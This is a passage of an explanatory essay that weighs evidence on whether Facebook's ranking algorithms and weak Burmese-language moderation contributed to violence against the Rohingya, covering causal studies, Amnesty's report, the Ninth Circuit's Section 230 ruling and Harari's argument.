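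The method is valid only if the hills affected the killing solely by blocking the radio signal, after adjusting for other differences between the villages. If they did, RTLM contributed to a genocide that would have happened without it. Yanagizawa-Drott also found that militia violence increased in villages near those with good reception, and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have missed the indirect effect, and comparing Facebook users with non-users could miss a similar one.

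In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook became more common, attacks rose more in places where more people used social media. That pattern alone could reflect some other difference between those places. But the link weakened when internet or Facebook outages cut people off, and technical faults do not depend on how much local people hate refugees.

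The American magazine Reason (2021) reported a study in Bosnia which found that using Facebook lowered ethnic tension. Bosnia also has a history of mass killing along ethnic lines, so the result is a reason not to assume that Facebook must have made things worse in Myanmar.

Ja's master's thesis attempts a similar analysis for Myanmar. It compares townships by their share of Facebook users and counts riots, protests and explosions aimed at Rohingya and other Muslims between 2010 and 2020. In the raw data, townships with more users had fewer incidents. After controlling for media exposure, population and living standards, Ja found that incidents were 4% to 11% more likely where more people used Facebook. A selection effect can cause this kind of reversal. The size of the estimate deserves little weight, though, because the user numbers are estimates from Facebook's advertising tool, apparently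 made after the incidents, and townships can differ in ways that no control captures.

*When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen, 2024) is the closest equivalent to the Rwandan study. It used differences in mobile phone coverage as a proxy for access to Facebook, and overall found no association between access and either the probability or the intensity of ethnic conflict. The one exception was the Rohingya crisis, where it found "suggestive evidence" that access was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict.

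That exception is the nearest thing to a measurement of whether Facebook made the violence more likely, and it points to a small effect, though not firmly. In an earlier version from 2021, Tähtinen reported that access to social media reduced conflict on average but possibly escalated it where ethnic tensions were particularly high. The average effect is absent from the later version, although both versions give some sign of a harmful effect in the tensest areas.

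Mobile coverage would also make a weaker natural experiment than Rwanda's hills. Phone companies tend to build masts first near towns and roads, which also make it easier for troops to arrive and for news of an attack to get out. A phone signal brings ordinary calls as well as Facebook, so its effects could not be attributed to Facebook alone. The clearance operations took place in one corner of one state, which leaves few separate places to compare. A World Bank blog describes a cleaner natural experiment in Myanmar, created by internet shutdowns after the 2021 military coup, but it concerns resistance to the coup and came more than three years after the Rohingya had fled.

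## What does the case show about the responsibility of platforms and their algorithms?

The studies of Myanmar compare people or places with more and less access to Facebook. None compares Facebook's ranking with another way of ordering the same posts, so arguments about the algorithm rest mostly on how ranking works in general. The judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, illustrated the refugees' theory with a user who publishes two posts. One is a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry. The other is a false story about Rohingya conspiring to harm Buddhists. Under engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely people are to react to them, this is supposed to happen:

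1. The rumour draws more reactions than the recipe. Angry nationalists like it and share it, and people argue in the comments.
2. Because of those reactions, the software places the rumour higher in other users' feeds.
3. More people see it there and react, which moves it up again.
4. The author notices the likes and comments, and writes more rumours and fewer recipes.

The audiences for the two posts can diverge quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook first shows each post to 100 people, then to 20 more for every reaction it gets. If 2% of viewers react to the recipe, it gains 40 viewers in the next round and 16 in the one after, and soon stops spreading. If 10% react to the rumour, it gains 200 and then 400, and keeps growing.

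This can happen without anyone programming the software to favour hatred of the Rohingya. The second and third steps depend on ranking, while the fourth depends mainly on people being able to see likes and comments. A feed sorted by date would remove the amplification, but the author might still learn from likes and comments that rumours are popular. The example explains how ranking could have made things worse in Myanmar, but not by how much.

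### Amnesty's evidence

Amnesty International concluded in its 2022 report that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm to the Rohingya. Much of its evidence about ranking comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked the year before, and most of those documents are not about Myanmar. A 2016 presentation on extremist groups in Germany attributed 64% of decisions to join such groups to Facebook's own recommendations. In a 2019 memo, staff wrote that features such as virality and recommendations were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. So people inside the company believed that its software spread extremism. This makes it likelier that the same thing happened in Myanmar, but they were not measuring what people there saw in 2017.

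Two pieces of Amnesty's evidence concern ranking or recommendations in Myanmar. In 2014 Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech by offering stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. Activists noticed that the stickers seemed to make the hateful posts more visible, apparently because the software counted them as engagement like any other. The second piece is an internal document from 2020 about a video of the monk Wirathu, whom Facebook had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the video's views came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they watched something else. This is the most direct evidence that Facebook's software promoted anti-Rohingya figures to people who had not looked for them, but it dates from three years after the massacres. The sticker campaign predates the massacres, but the evidence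 about its effect comes from activists' observations rather than a count of views.

Amnesty is on firmer ground when it argues that the company knew of the danger and did too little. Some of the warnings appear in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow from 2018:

- In November 2013 Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford University, met Facebook's head of communications and public policy and described the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.
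- During 2014 Schissler, whose work on threats against "traitors" came later, told Facebook staff in a series of conversations how people were using the platform to spread hatred.
- In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the part in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda.

The Mandalay riot of July 2014 was a warning in itself. Yet Stecklow found that in early 2015 only two people who reviewed problem posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. The company still had at least two years before August 2017 to hire more Burmese speakers.

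Amnesty argues that these failures give Meta a duty to make amends under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles distinguish between a company that causes a harm, one that contributes to it, and one whose products or services are only linked to it through somebody else. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to provide a remedy. It can contribute by making it easier for another party to do harm, even if that party would have found some other way. Amnesty and New America could therefore both be right, because the army might have attacked without Facebook and Meta might still owe the survivors something. But a company must have some effect on a harm to contribute to it. If better moderation and a different feed would have changed nothing for any Rohingya, Meta would not have contributed, however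 badly it had behaved.

The principles are also not law that a court can enforce against a company. When young Rohingya refugees asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh, the company refused, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy. Responding to Amnesty's report, Rafael Frankel, one of Meta's policy directors for Asia, said that the company supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had voluntarily given data to the IIMM and to The Gambia. Sharing the data may well have helped the case against the army, but it did not answer Amnesty's argument about ranking.

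### The lawsuit against Meta

Refugees also sued Meta in an American court. A woman who had fled Myanmar after the army detained her father filed the suit in California in 2021, and a second woman later joined her. They sued on behalf of Rohingya refugees as a class and asked for "at least $150 billion", arguing mainly that Facebook was a defective product and that Meta had been negligent in designing it. The district court dismissed the suit because they had filed it after a two-year time limit. The Lemkin Institute dates the ruling to 2024.

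On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It relied on Section 230, the 1996 law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. The refugees had tried to avoid the law by suing over Facebook's design rather than anyone's posts. The judges compared this with an earlier case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which the plaintiffs said encouraged reckless driving. Snapchat could be liable because the filter was dangerous without anyone else's content, whereas Facebook's ranking, by the refugees' own account, did harm only because of what other people had written. The court had already held in earlier decisions that matching users with posts is something publishers do.

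The refugees also argued that Myanmar's law should apply, since it has no such immunity. Their expert could not find any case in Myanmar about a social media company, and the judges rejected the argument.

Section 230 does not protect a service that helps to make the content unlawful. The judges found that Facebook had not done so, partly because there was "no plausible allegation" that its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others. This does not show that the algorithm was harmless. Engagement-based ranking is thought to do its damage by applying the same formula to every post, so that a rumour ranks above a recipe because people react to it more.

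The judges noticed a difficulty in the refugees' theory. If Facebook's algorithm was the same everywhere, something else has to explain why a genocide followed in Myanmar and not in the many other countries where people used Facebook. The refugees answer in their complaint that people in Myanmar were new to the internet and bad at judging what they read. A more obvious explanation is that Myanmar's army had plans to expel the Rohingya and a history of doing so. The algorithm cannot explain the violence alone, but it may still have contributed, because a feature that is harmless in most places can be dangerous in a country already close to mass violence.

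No court has tested whether Facebook caused any of the violence. The judges assumed the complaint's factual claims were true, as courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the outset, and held that the refugees would still lose. Facebook did not have to produce its ranking data or let its engineers be questioned under oath. So neither the ruling nor the judges' repetition of the allegations is evidence of Facebook's guilt or innocence.

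Other claims against social media companies have reached a jury. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who said that addiction to social media had led to her depression and anxiety. The jury also recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her claim involved a shorter chain of causes because she was both the user and the person harmed. A Rohingya villager would have to show how Facebook affected other people, and that those people or the army would have acted differently without it.

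### All three judges criticise the law

The judges agreed that precedent bound them, but all three wrote or joined opinions saying it was wrong. Judge Berzon, with Judge Fletcher, would limit the immunity to traditional publishing decisions, such as whether to print, withdraw or alter something. In her view, recommending posts is closer to the work of a matchmaker or a direct marketer. She relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court described platforms' choices about how to order posts as their own expression. If a recommendation is Facebook's own speech, it isn't information "provided by another", and Section 230 does not cover it. Without the precedent, she would have held that the law did not block the refugees' claims.

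Judge Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, agreed that the court had stretched the law too far, but he wanted to wait for a case about a modern algorithm that tailors its recommendations to each user before correcting it. He wrote that Facebook's 2009 system did not do that. Berzon pointed out that the complaint also describes recommendations based on users' interests. *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026) concludes that both judges would remove the immunity from modern personalised algorithms, and that only Nelson would keep it for the simpler kind.

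The two judges disagreed about what the complaint alleged, and its allegations are weak evidence of what people in Myanmar saw. The army's largest campaign was in 2017, and Facebook had changed its ranking many times since 2009. Whether the older system was "primitive", as Nelson thought, has little bearing on what the newer one showed people that year.

In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent defender of Section 230, objects to the judges' whole approach. They could have decided only whether the suit was late, but they left that question alone, so the refugees would still lose without Section 230. He also thinks it pointless to narrow the law to rescue claims that would fail for other reasons. Nelson himself doubted that Facebook counts as a "product" under California law.

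Goldman is right that winning the argument over Section 230 would not by itself revive the suit. But he overstates his case when he writes that the judges raised Section 230 on their own initiative. According to the opinion, Meta had relied on it in the lower court and in its written answer to the appeal.

Goldman's deeper objection is that recommending is part of publishing, since a publisher chooses some books over others and then promotes the ones it prints. That is a fair description, but publishers outside the internet can be liable for what they print, and online services escape that liability only because Congress gave them an exemption. His argument shows why the exemption might cover ranking, but not that a company bears no responsibility for how it ranks.

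In May 2026 the refugees' lawyers asked for a new hearing before eleven of the court's judges (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The suit is not on the Ninth Circuit's 1 November list, *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), so the court had not granted the request by then.

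Two days later, other judges cited the April ruling in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a case about sex trafficking on Instagram. They rejected the claims about Instagram's recommendations but let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Meta had given users no adequate way to report trafficking. The Rohingya plaintiffs had similarly complained that people could post in Burmese but report posts only in English. Their lawyers mentioned this complaint once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the court treated it as abandoned. Section 230 might not have barred it, but the time limit would still have been an obstacle.

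### An editor or a printing press?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses Myanmar as a prominent example in *Nexus* (2024), his book on information networks and artificial intelligence. He argues that Facebook's algorithms differed from earlier technologies because they made "active and fateful decisions". They chose which posts to show, so he calls them "more akin to newspaper editors than to printing presses". In his account, people programmed them to increase engagement, and they learned by trial and error that outrage worked. He thinks that even if the algorithms deserve only a hundredth of the blame, this was the first ethnic cleansing that was partly the fault of decisions by a nonhuman intelligence.

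Meta's lawyers make the same comparison with newspapers for the opposite purpose. In Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request to the US Supreme Court in a case about children's use of social media, they liken the ordering of posts to a newspaper's choice of front-page stories. They conclude that Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech both protect it. This argument is hard to reconcile with the picture of a neutral platform that malicious people misused. If ranking is Meta's editorial judgment, then whatever it promoted in Myanmar was partly Meta's choice, even if the law shields the company from liability.

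Harari is right that the software selected posts, and that this made Facebook different from a radio transmitter. His claims about the effect of that selection have weaker support. Nobody has published data on how often Facebook recommended anti-Rohingya posts in 2016 and 2017, or how many people would have seen them in a feed ordered by date. Some material, such as the private messages of September 2017, clearly didn't depend on ranking to spread.

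The army's troll accounts also manipulated the ranking by producing the kind of activity that engagement-based ranking rewards. The software may have promoted a post because soldiers had supplied the reactions. Even in giving the algorithms only a hundredth of the blame, Harari assumes that they made some difference to the violence, and nobody has measured that difference.

In *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (2021), Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal criticise the assessment that Facebook commissioned from BSR for not investigating the company's ranking and recommendation algorithms. The assessment appeared more than a year after the massacres. Latonero and Agarwal doubt that the usual methods for assessing a company's effect on human rights are adequate for AI systems, whose algorithms themselves need to be examined before harm is done.

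Uncertainty about causes weakens this argument much less than it weakens Harari's, because this one requires only that ranking could plausibly have been dangerous and that nobody had checked. A proper study in 2015 might have found that ranking mattered less than Facebook's shortage of Burmese speakers, which would also have been useful to know. It would also have had to collect the figures on exposure that researchers still lack. The proposal's weakness is that Facebook did not act on the warnings it already had, including a visiting journalist's, and could have ignored an assessment too.

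### Fault without a known share of the harm

Facebook could be at fault for how it ran its service in Myanmar whatever effect that had on the army, just as a driver who goes through a red light has done something wrong even if the road turns out to be empty. This kind of fault depends on what the company knew at the time. By the middle of 2015, several people had warned it about the danger, a riot had followed a false post, and it had almost nobody who could read Burmese. Hiring more Burmese-speaking moderators would have been cheap for a company of its size, and it had enough reason to do so without proof that posts cause massacres.

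Proof of negligence would justify criticism of Facebook, and rules that make companies staff a service properly before it becomes a country's main source of news. It would not justify $150 billion in damages, because a court would also have to find that the negligence caused the losses, just as a careless driver owes compensation for an injury only if he hurts someone. Amnesty's demand for a remedy requires more than negligence but less than proof that the harm would not have happened without Facebook. Facebook must have made a real contribution to it.

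Because of this distinction, New America's argument that the army would have acted anyway is a good reply to someone who blames Facebook for the whole expulsion, but not to Madden. Two years before the army acted, Madden had told the company what might happen and what part it might play.
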